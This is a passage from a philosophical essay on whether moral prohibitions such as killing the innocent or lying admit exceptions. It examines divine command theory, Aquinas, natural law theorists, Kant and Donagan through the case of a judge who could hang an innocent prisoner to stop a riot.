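That claim is hard to accept. Geach considers only an absolute law or no command at all, but God might have commanded people to avoid lying except in emergencies, or to use their best judgment when the stakes are very high. The knowledge that lying is generally undesirable fits all of these laws equally well. A "No Parking" sign is different because it states the rule. Drivers who merely notice that parked cars usually block the street have not learned that the city forbids parking there at all times. Geach himself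 says that a sane and honest person need not see that lying is absolutely excluded.

His better argument is that people are bad at recognising real exceptions. Bernard Williams, who did not rely on providence, gave a related reason for regarding some acts as "absolutely out", in a passage Moreland quotes. Williams thought that once people ask which extreme situations would justify such acts, they come to see extreme and ordinary situations as differing in degree. They may then find it irrational not to think about consequences in ordinary situations too.

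Both arguments are good reasons to distrust a judge who claims to have found an exception, but neither shows that there are no exceptions. They also have less force when the facts are clear. The judge knows that the prisoner is innocent and need not have any personal interest in the result. The prediction that the riot will kill ten people is less certain, but if uncertainty is the only problem, a reliable enough prediction would remove it.

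### Obedience and power

Geach expected critics to call his view "plain power-worship". He accepted the description, but said that worshipping the supreme power is quite different from cringing before earthly ones. He argued that a tyrant's threats give those who fear God no reason to fear the tyrant, because no suffering can reach them unless God allows it. Geach also distinguished this fear from grudging obedience, since proper fear of God removes even the wish to disobey and get away with it.

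Geach only partly answers the worry that a cruel God would have the same power. He thinks people discover God's law through their knowledge of what is bad, and would reject a revelation from a lying god, so they could not mistake just any order from a powerful being for the moral law. But their reason for obeying still comes from God's power. Stern, defending Anscombe, suggests gratitude as the source of God's authority, but Geach agrees with Hobbes that gratitude would not justify unreserved obedience without fear of God's irresistible power.

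Fear of punishment also fails to answer the objector who asked whether the judge is the only person to be considered, since a judge might be willing to go to hell to save ten people. McPherson objects that such reasons are extrinsic because they leave out what is wrong with killing the victim. Punishment would also give the judge another selfish reason to refuse, so Geach needs the claim that disobedience cannot help the ten either.

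### Whether providence fits the disasters that happen

On its most natural reading, that claim is false. People sometimes save lives by lying, and hanging the prisoner might well end the riot. Geach admits that the wicked can use God's creation against God's commandments "for the moment", and calls this a sort of miracle or mystery. He thinks the world would more naturally frustrate and torment them, and that only God's mercy prevents this.

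Geach could say instead that disobedience achieves only what God allows, but the same is true of obedience. God might allow the hanging to save ten people, just as God might allow the judge's refusal to lead to their deaths. Geach would need to add that God makes up for any good that people give up by obeying, or cancels any good that they achieve by disobeying. Neither claim follows from God's control of events.

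Geach also does not promise that obedience will turn out well in this life. His example is Eleazar, an old scribe in Second Maccabees who accepted martyrdom rather than break God's law. Geach thought Eleazar could look forward only to Sheol, the shadowy Hebrew underworld, but still praised his choice. The disasters of history therefore do not refute Geach, who never said that God would prevent them. But they make his assurance less useful to the judge, because the ten may die anyway. The judge could be confident only that their deaths had some place in God's government of the world.

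### Maitzen's argument that providence would remove the duty to help

A believer could give the judge more comfort by saying that God will make the deaths good for the people who die. Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, argues that a God who did this would also remove our duty to help people. He starts from theodical individualism, which several theists accept. Under this principle, God necessarily permits undeserved, involuntary human suffering only if it ultimately produces a net benefit for the sufferer. He defends it by arguing that a perfect God would never use people merely as means to someone else's good.

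Maitzen's main example is David Rothenberg, who was six when his father set him on fire in 1983. David suffered third-degree burns over 90% of his body. Anyone who could easily and safely have prevented this ought to have done so. But if God exists and the principle is true, the burning produced a net benefit for David. Maitzen compares it to a painful vaccination that always benefits the recipient and has no gentler alternative, which nobody has a duty to prevent. God might command people to prevent suffering anyway, but Maitzen thinks our duty to help David does not come entirely from commands. He concludes that God does not exist.

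One reply is that David will receive infinite happiness in heaven. Maitzen answers that compensating someone for an injury does not justify it unless the injury was somehow necessary. The philosopher Eleonore Stump replies instead that people cannot tell which suffering will benefit whom, so it is reasonable for them to relieve as much as they can. Maitzen objects that helping David is a duty, not merely reasonable. He adds that the worse the suffering is, the more confident a believer should be that God permitted it for the victim's benefit, so the reason to prevent it would be weakest in the worst cases.

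Geach's essay does not endorse theodical individualism, so Maitzen's argument does not refute it directly. But the argument does reveal a problem with using providence to reassure the judge. If the judge may stop worrying about the ten because God will make their deaths benefit them, then the hanging would benefit the prisoner too, and the judge would lose one of the most obvious reasons not to order it.

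Lovering, in *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, replies that Maitzen's argument depends on the false assumption that nobody can have a duty to prevent an act that benefits the person it is done to. Suppose a doctor is about to force surgery on a competent adult who has rational grounds for refusing it. Other people should stop the doctor even though the surgery would benefit the patient, because forcing it on the patient is seriously immoral. Lovering holds that, other things being equal, people have a duty to prevent seriously immoral acts. Burning a child is such an act even if the child somehow gains from it.

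This is a good answer for cases like David's, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that we would never have a duty to prevent suffering. It also gives an absolutist the right reason not to hang the prisoner, but that reason, that the act is wrong whatever good God brings out of it, does not come from providence. The answer does not explain why anyone should rescue a child from a fire started by lightning, since nobody is acting immorally in that case.

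Lovering's principle seems to give God a duty to save David as well. Lovering suggests that God may have sufficient reasons not to save him, and that these would not excuse a bystander who lacks them. In his example, Miller knows that if the boy is saved, a gang will torture and burn him and his siblings, while Lewis knows nothing about the gang. Miller's knowledge does not release Lewis from the duty to help. Maitzen (2010), in *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, had already rejected a similar suggestion from Jerome Gellman, who thought God might have to balance obligations to everybody. A person who has promised two friends a lift at the same time may have to disappoint one of them, but Maitzen cannot see how a perfect being could end up in that position.

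Critics say that if God has reasons people cannot know, people may also be unable to decide what they ought to do. *A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists* (Tomaszewski, 2017) answers with an idea from Geach's earlier work, that "good" has no meaning apart from the kind of thing it describes. A good car may be fast and a good teacher patient, as Nieswandt explains. Similarly, what makes a human action good may differ from what makes it good for God to permit a disaster. A judge could then know that hanging the prisoner is a bad human action without knowing why God allows riots.

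## Whether God's authority makes prohibitions exceptionless

Geach tried to show that disobeying God can never do any good. Many believers would tell the judge more simply that God has forbidden killing the innocent and that no human court can make exceptions to God's law. This answer treats God's command as the source of the prohibition, but philosophers have long doubted that a command can make anything wrong. Even if it can, a lawgiver with the authority to forbid an act would seem to have the authority to permit it.

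### The Euthyphro dilemma

The argument Geach tried to refute comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks, as Vogt (2020) puts it, whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If God forbids murder because it is wrong, the command does not make it wrong. If murder is wrong only because God forbids it, God seems to have had no moral reason to forbid murder rather than a harmless act such as gardening.

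Miller (2011) argues in *Moral Absolutes and the Divine Command*, an essay for the online journal Public Discourse, that if God had commanded people to slaughter and eat their firstborn sons, a divine command theorist would have to call this obligatory. Someone might reply that God could not command it. Miller answers that there must be a reason why not, and that the same reason almost certainly makes the act wrong without any command.

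*The Psychopath Challenge to Divine Command Theory* (Wielenberg 2023) names Robert Adams, C. Stephen Evans and William Lane Craig as the theory's most prominent contemporary advocates. The usual modern answer to the Euthyphro dilemma is that God's nature is the standard of goodness, while God's commands create obligations. On this view, the commands are not arbitrary because they express a loving character. In Craig's words, they "flow necessarily from His moral nature". *Divine Command Metaethics Modified* (Adams 1979) identifies wrongness with being contrary to God's commands, but does not claim that the word "wrong" means this. An atheist can therefore use the word correctly without thinking about God.

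The philosopher William Alston compared God to the standard metre, a bar that once defined the unit. Other objects were a metre long if they matched the bar, and it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was a metre long. Similarly, in Alston's view, people are good if they resemble God, and nobody needs a further standard to show that God is good.

*A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value* (Büttner and Dolby, 2025) argues that the comparison between God and the metre bar fails. People could pick out the metre bar without knowing what a metre was. But when Craig explains why God's nature should be the standard, he says that God is by definition worthy of worship and that only a morally perfect being is worthy of worship. He therefore uses the idea of moral perfection to choose the standard that is supposed to define it. To avoid this circle, he would have to describe God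 in non-moral terms, for instance as the loving and compassionate being in the Bible.

Once we have that description, however, we no longer need God to apply the word "good". Suppose someone defined a bachelor as anyone with the same gender and marital status as Dorian Gray. You would look in Oscar Wilde's novel, find that he is an unmarried man, and then be able to identify bachelors without referring to him. Similarly, if good people are loving and compassionate, we can recognise them whether or not God exists. The metre bar is different, because no description of an imaginary bar could tell anyone how long a metre is.

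This objection is convincing against defining "good" by reference to God. It is less effective if God's nature is what goodness turns out to be, as water turned out to be H2O long after people began talking about water. But Koons (2012), in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, objects that this version strips God's nature of any features that would make God's goodness intelligible. If God is good because God is loving, love seems to be good independently of God, but if love is good only because God has it, calling God good tells us very little.

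Even if the modern answer succeeds, it does not make prohibitions absolute. A loving God might be unable to command cruelty for its own sake, but a judge who hangs the prisoner to save ten people is not acting for the sake of cruelty, and God presumably loves the ten as well. If God's commands follow necessarily from God's nature, the law about killing could not have been different, but it might still include an exception for riots.

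Audi (2007), in *Divine Command Morality and the Autonomy of Ethics*, formulates a divine command theory on which basic moral principles are necessary truths that God's will does not determine. An act's being obligatory can still consist in God's commanding it, but there are limits, which people can know by reason, on what God can command. A believer could include the prohibition on killing the innocent among these limits. The prohibition would then have no exceptions, but not because God commanded it.

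### Aquinas and the commands that seem to break the commandments

In several biblical stories, God seems to order people to do what the Ten Commandments forbid. He tells the prophet Hosea to marry a harlot and have children with her, and he tells the Israelites to plunder the Egyptians as they leave Egypt. He also commands Abraham to sacrifice his innocent son Isaac, though he stops him in time. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that fornication, theft and killing the innocent are always wrong, but he also thought that God's commands are never unjust, so he had to explain how both could be true.

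Aquinas gave two answers to the question of whether God can grant dispensations, which release someone from a commandment. In one, he distinguishes the first three of the Ten Commandments, which concern God, from the other seven, which concern other people. God cannot release anyone from the first three, because nothing good remains in a person who turns away from God. But God can suspend the other seven while keeping the person directed towards God. In his other answer, Aquinas says that God cannot grant a dispensation from any of the ten, because God is justice itself.

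Lovás (2022), in *Question of Dispensation of the Intrinsically Evil Acts*, presents the stricter answer as a later development of Aquinas's view. Lee, in *Permanence of the Ten Commandments*, points out that Aquinas's early commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theology textbook, allows dispensations in its first book, denies them in its third and allows them again in its fourth. He is unlikely to have changed his mind twice in one work, and Lee concludes that he was using "dispensation" in a loose and a strict sense.

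Hollowell (2025), in *Divine Authority and Absolute Moral Norms*, thinks God's command overrides moral norms. He quotes Aquinas's statement that someone who kills an innocent person in obedience to God commits no sin, and infers that no system of rules, including the Ten Commandments, can replace God as the final authority on what to do. He uses this idea to defend Pope Francis's teaching that divorced and remarried Catholics should discern with a pastor what God wants in their own situation, instead of only applying a general rule.

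Finnis objects that if killing an innocent person is permissible even once, "people will make exceptions for themselves". Hollowell replies that people who obey God are not making their own exceptions. This reply is fair if God really gave the command, but people still have to decide whether God did. Francis requires them to consult the Church, whereas Abraham consulted nobody. As Hollowell notes, Aquinas even held that people who mistakenly believe God has commanded an intrinsically evil act commit a mortal sin if they don't do it. On this view, a judge who sincerely but wrongly believed that God had commanded the prisoner's death would sin by sparing him.

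On Lee's interpretation, God changes the facts so that the act is no longer of the kind the rule forbids, and the rule itself has no exception. Theft means taking what belongs to someone else, but everything ultimately belongs to God, who can transfer the Egyptians' gold to the Israelites. Fornication requires a partner who is not your spouse, and God, as the author of marriage, can make the woman Hosea's wife. Aquinas argued that everyone is under a sentence of death for the sin of Adam and Eve, and that God may carry out this sentence at any time. If God had let Abraham kill Isaac, Abraham would have been acting as an executioner rather than committing murder.

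### Whether the second explanation is only a change of words

The theologians John Milhaven and John Dedek thought this sort of explanation makes the commandments empty. Aquinas writes that nobody should be killed unjustly. If that only means that nobody should be killed when killing is wrong, everybody can accept it, including a judge who thinks a particular hanging is right. Lee answers that Aquinas used "just" to describe a certain order in how people share and exchange goods. He also points out that Aquinas considered it evil in itself to kill a person who has kept their human dignity, but permissible for the state to execute a criminal who has lost it by sinning gravely. Whether or not that distinction is right, it gives the commandment more content than a ban on killing when killing is wrong.

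Lee's explanation works well for theft. If a car's owner gives it to you just before you drive it away, you are not stealing it, even though you make the same movements. Human authorities can also change who owns something, and Aquinas thought that extreme need could make another person's property your own. The case of Hosea is similar if God can join people in marriage, and Lovás thinks God was simply telling Hosea to marry a prostitute.

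It works less well for Isaac, who has done nothing to deserve death unless everyone deserves it from birth. Lee adds that Abraham would not have intended the death directly. According to Aquinas, God intends only the order of justice in punishing, and Lee argues that someone who carries out a superior's project has no separate project of their own. But God told Abraham to kill his son, so it is hard to believe that Abraham would not have intended the death. By similar reasoning, the hangman in the judge's case could say that he intended only public order. Aquinas would not have excused him, because he thought that officials must disobey a manifestly unjust sentence. But the hangman's duty to refuse does not show that he would intend the death if he obeyed.

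So the explanation is more than a verbal trick, but it narrows the rule to a ban on killing an innocent person on human authority. This rule can still be absolute, because saving ten lives, or ten million, does not give the judge God's authority. But God's authority would create an exception to a broader rule against ever killing an innocent person.

Lovás argues that lying is different because even God cannot command it. Aquinas thought that words are by nature signs of what the speaker thinks, so saying what you don't believe always misuses them. God can transfer gold to a new owner, but he cannot make a lie match what the speaker thinks. When the Egyptian midwives deceived Pharaoh to save Hebrew babies, Aquinas said that God rewarded them for their fear of God and not for the lie. Lovás accepts that this view rules out lying even to Nazis who ask a householder whether any Jews are hiding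 inside, and he recommends an answer such as "Come and look" instead.

Aquinas's strictest prohibition is on lying, which he considers wrong by its nature, so that even God's authority cannot create an exception. This has the strange result that God could authorise Abraham to kill a child but could not authorise the midwives to lie.

### Scotus and Grisez on what God could permit

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote a generation after Aquinas, gave God more freedom. John Hare's *Can We Be Good With God?* (2002) defends a divine command theory based on Scotus's work. Scotus thought that if God creates people, God must make union with God their final end, so the commandment to love God is necessary. But God did not have to choose any particular route to that end. The commandments about other people fit human nature extremely well, but they are contingent, so God could have given different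 ones.

Hare thinks this answers the charge that God's commands are arbitrary, because the route God chose does lead to the destination. But other routes might have led there too. God could have chosen a law that allowed judges to sacrifice one person to save ten, or one that forbade it. A believer who accepts Scotus's view cannot discover which law God chose just by thinking about what killing is, because if the prohibition has no exceptions, that is the result of God's choice.

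The American Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez rejected the idea that God makes exceptions to moral prohibitions. In *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), he wrote that people in Old Testament times accepted that the end does not justify the means "unless God commands or authorizes otherwise". They assumed that God approved of their conventional morality, including their wars and many death penalties. Grisez thought that Abraham followed "what was taken to be a divine command", and that Christians should no longer use such stories to justify killing. He believed that God cannot want people to destroy a basic human good, even for the sake of religion.

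This makes the prohibition much firmer than Aquinas's, but Grisez has to say that the Bible records a sincere moral mistake by people it praises. He also has to explain, without appealing to a command, why even God could not want such a killing.

### Goods that cannot be weighed

Grisez, Finnis and Christopher Tollefsen defend a version of natural law theory that starts from basic goods, such as life, friendship and aesthetic experience, which are the ultimate reasons people have for doing anything. In *Toward a Consistent Natural-Law Ethics of Killing*, Grisez (1970) contrasted his approach with utilitarianism, which cannot consistently treat any human life as inviolable.

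Grisez's later book states the rule that nobody should choose to destroy, damage or impede one instance of a basic good because they have a stronger desire for another. One of his examples is a military commander who tortures children to get information that will save many lives. Grisez thinks reason gives the commander the same kind of grounds for respecting the children as for saving the others. Since reason does not rank the two, the commander must be following whichever desire feels stronger. The rule covers harm chosen as an end or a means, but it may be permissible to accept similar harm as a side effect.

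Tollefsen used this approach to condemn the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An article of his at the Catholic Education Resource Center describes each human life as having "intrinsic and incommensurable value", meaning that lives have no common measure. In Public Discourse (2011), he asked what made the lives of the Americans the bombs saved a greater good than the lives of the Japanese women and children they killed. He concluded that talk of a "greater good" makes no sense here, because saving the Americans did not preserve everything good about the Japanese lives and add something more.

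The argument seems to forbid more than the Christian tradition did. *Finnis and Aquinas on the Good of Life* (2002) presents Finnis's argument that human life is a basic good and acting against a basic good is always wrong, so deliberately taking human life is always wrong. Finnis concludes that capital punishment is immoral, although Aquinas allowed it. If the judge found the real culprit, Aquinas might permit the hanging, but Finnis and Grisez would not, because they hold that a guilty person's life is still a basic good.

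### O'Brien, Tollefsen and Miller on whether reason is enough

Matthew O'Brien replied to Tollefsen in Public Discourse that nobody can demonstrate a moral absolute without appealing to God. Like Geach, he thought people could see without God that an act such as killing the innocent is evil, but could not prove that they must never do it. Without God's legislation, people with a good upbringing might still perceive, as Aristotle did, that some acts are out of the question. O'Brien did not object to relying on this intuition, but he denied that it amounts to proof.

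He also objected that if the good of life produces an absolute rule against killing, the good of aesthetic experience should produce absolute rules against destroying artworks or interrupting people who are looking at paintings. His second objection was that Tollefsen had assumed without argument that people can always avoid acting against a basic good, whereas in a tragic dilemma every available option would be wrong.

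Tollefsen's reply does not discuss the paintings. A defender could say that a painting is only a source of aesthetic experience, not an instance of the good itself. The defender would find it harder to explain why people may interrupt someone absorbed in a painting, because Grisez's rule forbids impeding a basic good as well as destroying it.

Tollefsen has a better answer about dilemmas. He argues that absolute rules only forbid actions, so anyone can obey all of them at once by refraining, though the outcome may be terrible. Duties to feed your family or serve your country are not absolute, and they give way when they conflict with a prohibition. If he is right, absolutists do not need Geach's assurance that God prevents conflicts between prohibitions.

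Tollefsen argued that recognising an act as intrinsically evil means recognising that nobody should do it without a justification. The only possible justification would be a greater good, which he had argued does not exist. He also raised Pufendorf's circle, the problem that without an independent reason to obey, God would just be the person "with the biggest stick". But he agreed that few people would keep to absolute prohibitions under severe temptation without religious belief. Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God* raises a similar worry, asking what can assure people that breaking moral norms never really serves human fulfilment. In both cases, God gives people confidence or motivation, but the prohibition has some other basis.

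Miller took a similar view of God's role, writing that God's legislation serves "not to ground the absolute prohibition but to enforce it". Unlike O'Brien, he thought Aristotle had offered an argument for absolute prohibitions. For Aristotle, a virtuous action avoids both excess and deficiency, and words like "adultery" and "murder" already imply one or the other, so looking for the right amount of adultery is like looking for a moderate amount of excess. Miller restated this in terms of ends. If your end is to provide medical care in a hospital, embezzling its funds will never advance that end. If human beings have a natural final end, some actions will never advance that either.

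According to Miller, O'Brien then argued that without God the final end is too vague to rule out killing the innocent in every case. Miller replied in Public Discourse that Aquinas's account of the end, the vision of God's essence, is no more precise. He admitted that any end allows bizarre exceptions. If killing one innocent man would lead millions of people to repent and reach heaven, it would seem to advance even Aquinas's end. Similarly, deliberately letting the other team score the winning run normally loses a baseball game, but it might win one if the batter, ashamed of his team's cheating, confessed and the umpires made his team forfeit.

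Miller's solution was to limit which consequences people are responsible for. In law, defendants are not generally liable for other people's intentional wrongdoing, even if they could foresee it. He therefore thought Truman should have considered the Japanese civilians the bombs would kill, but not the people who would die in an invasion, since those deaths would have been the fault of the Japanese authorities. The judge could likewise say that any deaths in the riot would be the rioters' fault.

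This does not give Miller an absolute prohibition. If the ten people would die in a flood unless the judge had the prisoner killed, no wrongdoer would be responsible for their deaths, so Miller would need another reason for the judge to disregard them. His rule about liability also determines only who is to blame for the deaths, not whether the judge has a reason to prevent them. A burglar is to blame for a burglary, but the risk of burglary is still a good reason to lock the door. Finally, Miller says he needs to show only that killing the innocent fails to advance the final end "in normal and usual circumstances", but an absolute prohibition must also cover unusual ones.

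In his last contribution to Public Discourse, Tollefsen avoided these problems by considering what people intend instead of what they cause. He described the final end as a communion of all persons, enjoying all the goods of persons. In his view, someone who intends an innocent person's death has a will that does not fit this end, whatever happens afterwards. He also suggested that God's commandments might be reminders and authoritative invitations more than orders, through which God tells people what already separates them from him and from each other.

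### Whether incommensurability forbids the hanging

If lives have no common measure, the judge cannot appeal to the greater good to defend either hanging the prisoner to save ten people or refusing to do so. But the fact that reason cannot rank two outcomes does not make one of them forbidden. Tollefsen still needs to explain why the hanging requires a justification and the refusal does not. His explanation must be that the judge would intend the prisoner's death but would only foresee the deaths of the ten. His argument then depends mainly on the distinction between intending and foreseeing, and much less on incommensurability than it first appears.

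Goods without a common scale can probably also be compared. Ross had no formula for weighing a promise against the needs of accident victims, but he thought their needs mattered more. Foot's tram driver should steer towards the one person rather than the five, and the obvious reason is that fewer people will die. Tollefsen could say that the driver does not intend anybody's death, so the prohibition on intentional killing does not apply. But if numbers matter in the driver's case, it cannot be meaningless for the judge to count the ten. Tollefsen would have to say that numbers matter in general but can never justify intentional killing.

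Tollefsen's argument about the will supports this claim more directly. It applies to floods as well as riots, and it does not depend on whether lives can be added up. However, a judge who favours the hanging could say that they would gladly will a community of all eleven people if that were possible, but that refusing to hang anyone will leave only one of them alive. Tollefsen would answer that the judge still intends to destroy a member of that community. Someone who does not already think this settles the matter will probably want a further reason.

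O'Brien might say that Tollefsen is now relying on intuition rather than argument. But O'Brien's own solution requires God's law to have no exception for this case, and his evidence for that is Geach's claim that knowing a practice to be generally undesirable amounts to receiving a divine law against it.

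## Absolute prohibitions from reason alone

Tollefsen used reason to argue for absolute prohibitions, but doubted that many people would keep to them under severe temptation without religious belief. Kant, Alan Donagan, Alan Gewirth and Thomas Nagel tried to explain, without appealing to God's commands or providence, why there are things nobody may do to another person. The first three concluded that people must never do these things, but Nagel thought that in an extreme situation it might be wrong to do them and also wrong to refuse.

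### Kant's formula of humanity

Kant (1724–1804) thought that moral requirements apply to people regardless of what they want, and that they all come from a single principle of reason. He stated this principle in several ways in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The formula of humanity, the version most relevant to the judge's case, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant roughly meant the capacity to choose ends and pursue them rationally.

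Kant's argument starts with the things people pursue, such as a holiday or a new coat, which matter only because somebody wants them. If some requirements hold whatever anyone wants, Kant reasoned, they must rest on something whose value does not depend on wanting. He thought that people necessarily regard their own existence as rational beings as an end in itself. Everyone else does so for the same reason, so each person must treat the others as ends too.

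The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver agrees to this and earns a fare. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender cannot agree to this, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The prisoner in the judge's case has not agreed either, and the judge would be using his death to calm a crowd.

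Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises, from imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave people some choice about when and how much to do. The duty to save the ten people is imperfect, so it cannot justify breaking a perfect duty to the prisoner. But in a footnote, Kant defined a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination. A judge who hangs the prisoner to save ten strangers might not be acting from inclination, so this definition does not rule out every exception.

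Kant excluded them more clearly when he wrote about punishment. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he said that a court may never punish people merely to promote some other good, and must first find them guilty. He also rejected the saying of Caiaphas, which Ross later echoed, that one man should die rather than the whole people perish. In Kant's view, if justice perishes, human life on earth no longer has any value. The judge must therefore refuse to punish an innocent person even if the riot will kill ten million.

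The formula of humanity less clearly leads to this conclusion. If rational beings are so valuable, perhaps the judge should preserve as many of them as possible. Kant would answer that persons have a dignity and not a price, so nothing can replace them. But the ten are irreplaceable too, and, as with Grisez's incommensurable goods, being unable to trade one person for ten does not settle whom the judge should protect. Kant's better answer is that the judge would use the prisoner by hanging him but would use nobody by refusing. That difference is real, but a consequentialist will ask why it matters more than saving nine more lives.

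### The murderer at the door

In 1797 the Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant criticized a German philosopher for condemning even a lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing has hidden in your house. Constant thought that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that the murderer has no such right. Kant defended the prohibition in a short reply, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He argued that people who cannot avoid making a statement owe truthfulness to everyone, however much harm may result. He reasoned that contracts depend on trust in what people say, so a liar wrongs humanity in general even if the lie hurts nobody in particular.

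Kant also considered a case in which you tell the murderer that your friend is out, not knowing that he has slipped away, and the murderer leaves and kills him in the street. Kant thought that others could justly blame you for the death. If you had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house, and if they hadn't, you would not have been responsible. Anscombe held a very similar view, that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not of their good ones. Neither philosopher can use this principle to show that the lie was wrong, because liars are responsible under it only if the lie was wrong.

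Many of Kant's admirers think he made a mistake here, but it is hard to say which part of his theory led to it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that the formula of humanity forbids the lie, because the murderer cannot agree to being deceived. She thought Kant's other well-known formula, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, seems to permit it. A murderer who conceals his purpose assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers.

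Anscombe thought this other formula was useless as it stood. Cremaschi explains in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* that she objected that Kant never stipulated what counts as a relevant description of an action, and had not considered that someone might describe a lie as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". The same problem arises with the judge, who might be willing for every judge to follow the principle "execute an innocent person when nothing else will save ten". The formula of humanity is less vulnerable to this objection, because the judge uses the prisoner as a means no matter how he describes the hanging.

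Cremaschi argues that Anscombe adopted an impoverished picture of Kant from her consequentialist opponents. He thinks she did not need the theological doctrine of absolute prohibitions and could have used the more modest distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. But anyone who uses that distinction must still say which duties are perfect and how to word them. Kant's wording of the duty of truthfulness leads to a conclusion that most people reject. That is a reason to doubt his wording of other duties, but not to think every duty has exceptions.

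### Schopenhauer's charge that Kant's ethics is theology in disguise

Before Anscombe, Arthur Schopenhauer had already argued that the moral "ought" in Kant's ethics is left over from divine law. Schopenhauer, an atheist who admired much of Kant's philosophy, traced Kant's "thou shalt" to the Ten Commandments in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840). He thought a command makes sense only if somebody backs it with a threat or a promise, so an unconditional command is a contradiction in terms. In his view, Kant removed the commander, kept the command, and then used it to argue for belief in God. Schopenhauer compared him to a man at a masked ball who spends the evening courting a stranger who turns out to be his wife, because Kant's argument ended in the theology it had started from.

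Kant did argue from morality to God. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he said that reason requires people to promote the highest good, in which everyone is virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. He also held that nobody can have a duty to pursue something impossible, and that nothing in nature ensures that happiness is proportional to virtue. He concluded that people who take this duty seriously must assume that there is a God who can make happiness match virtue. He called this assumption a postulate because it meets a need of practical reason but does not amount to knowledge.

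In this argument, belief in God depends on the duty. Kant wrote in 1793 that people need neither the idea of a being above them to recognise their duty, nor any motive except the moral law to do it. He had earlier described a righteous unbeliever, like Spinoza, who is still bound by the law but sees honest people suffer as much as the wicked and has no hope that the highest good will ever come about. In the judge's case, Kant's God could offer hope that justice will finally prevail, but hanging the prisoner would be wrong even without that hope.

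Kant even used the moral law to judge supposed commands from God. Aquinas tried to show that Abraham could have killed Isaac without committing murder, but Kant disagreed in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). He wrote that Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but not certain that the voice was God's. Kant would hardly have written this if he had secretly based morality on divine commands.

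Schopenhauer's claim that every "ought" needs a threat or a promise is also doubtful. If you believe that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, you ought to believe that Socrates is mortal, even if nobody threatens or rewards you. Kant thought that the moral "ought" is a rational requirement too. In his view, it feels like a command because people are often tempted to do something else, and a perfectly rational being would do what the moral law requires without experiencing it as an "ought".

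This answers the charge of contradiction, but Schopenhauer also complained that Kant had not proved that any such law exists, and this complaint is stronger. A rational person obviously must avoid contradicting themselves, but it is much harder to see why they must not hang somebody to save ten others. By 1788 Kant had stopped trying to derive the moral law from anything more basic, and called our awareness of it a "fact of reason". Schopenhauer could say that people who grew up with the Ten Commandments would have this awareness whether or not it came from reason.

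### Donagan's principle of respect

The philosopher Alan Donagan thought that the prohibitions Anscombe attributed to divine law could survive without it. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), he set out to describe the part of the Hebrew-Christian moral tradition that does not depend on belief in God, which he called common morality. He tried to derive all of it from a single principle he took from Kant: everyone must respect every human being, including themselves, as a rational creature.

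Donagan connected this principle to particular rules by adding premises about what respect requires. A reader's summary, *The Theory of Morality Ch 3* (2010), quotes his argument about suicide. He thought it evident that people who respect themselves as rational creatures may not treat their own lives as "something to be taken at will", so suicide at will is wrong. This rule against suicide at will has no exceptions, but it is narrower than the traditional Christian rule because Donagan thought some circumstances make suicide permissible.

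Donagan dealt with the murderer at the door in a similar way. His rule against lying applies only to free communication between responsible people, and a householder facing a murderer is not communicating freely. This condition does not depend on the good the lie might do, so the rule is still an absolute prohibition, and people can keep it without betraying their friends.

Donagan thought the duty to help others was conditional too, since it requires only actions that are permissible in themselves. If the judge can save the ten only by having an innocent person killed, he has no duty to save them. Donagan applied this to catastrophes as well. He held that nobody may sacrifice the minimum conditions for a life worthy of a human being, even to save a whole community. On his view, the judge may therefore never have an innocent person killed to save others.

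Geach had relied on God to ensure that no one faces a choice between two forbidden acts through no fault of their own. Donagan thought that a well-made set of rules would ensure this. He borrowed Aquinas's distinction between people who face such a choice because they have already done wrong and people who face it innocently. A man who has promised to marry two women must break a promise, but he could have kept all the rules by not making the second promise, so his predicament does not show that the rules are inconsistent. They would be inconsistent only if an innocent person could not obey them all, and Donagan argued that this never happens under the rules of common morality.

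Kant had similarly held that two duties cannot conflict, because a duty is something a person must do, and nobody can be required to do two incompatible things. In his view, only the grounds of duties can conflict, and the stronger ground then determines what the duty is. This resembles Ross's account of the promise and the accident victims, except that Ross thought any ground could be outweighed.

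Donagan's solution works well for prohibitions that people can obey by doing nothing. Foot's tram driver is a harder case, because he will kill somebody whichever way he steers, and he may have done nothing wrong beforehand. Donagan would have to say that a driver who steers towards the one person does not fail to respect that person. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about the case as well as the general principle.

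Tomlinson thinks that respect for rational creatures is too vague an idea to support clear deductions anywhere in Donagan's system, so people who apply the principle have to fall back on their judgments about particular cases. A judge who favours the hanging could say that he wants as many of the eleven people as possible to survive because he respects them all. Donagan could reply that killing an innocent person for the benefit of others is always disrespectful, but the judge disputes exactly that, and the principle does not settle who is right.

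### Gewirth's derivation of rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to provide the proof that Schopenhauer found missing in Kant. He started from the premise that people act for purposes they think worth achieving, which even a burglar must accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarizes his argument as five claims that an agent who thinks consistently has to accept.

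1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I cannot expect to achieve any of my purposes without them.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to them.
5. All agents have rights to them, because my only reason for claiming these rights is that I am an agent with purposes.

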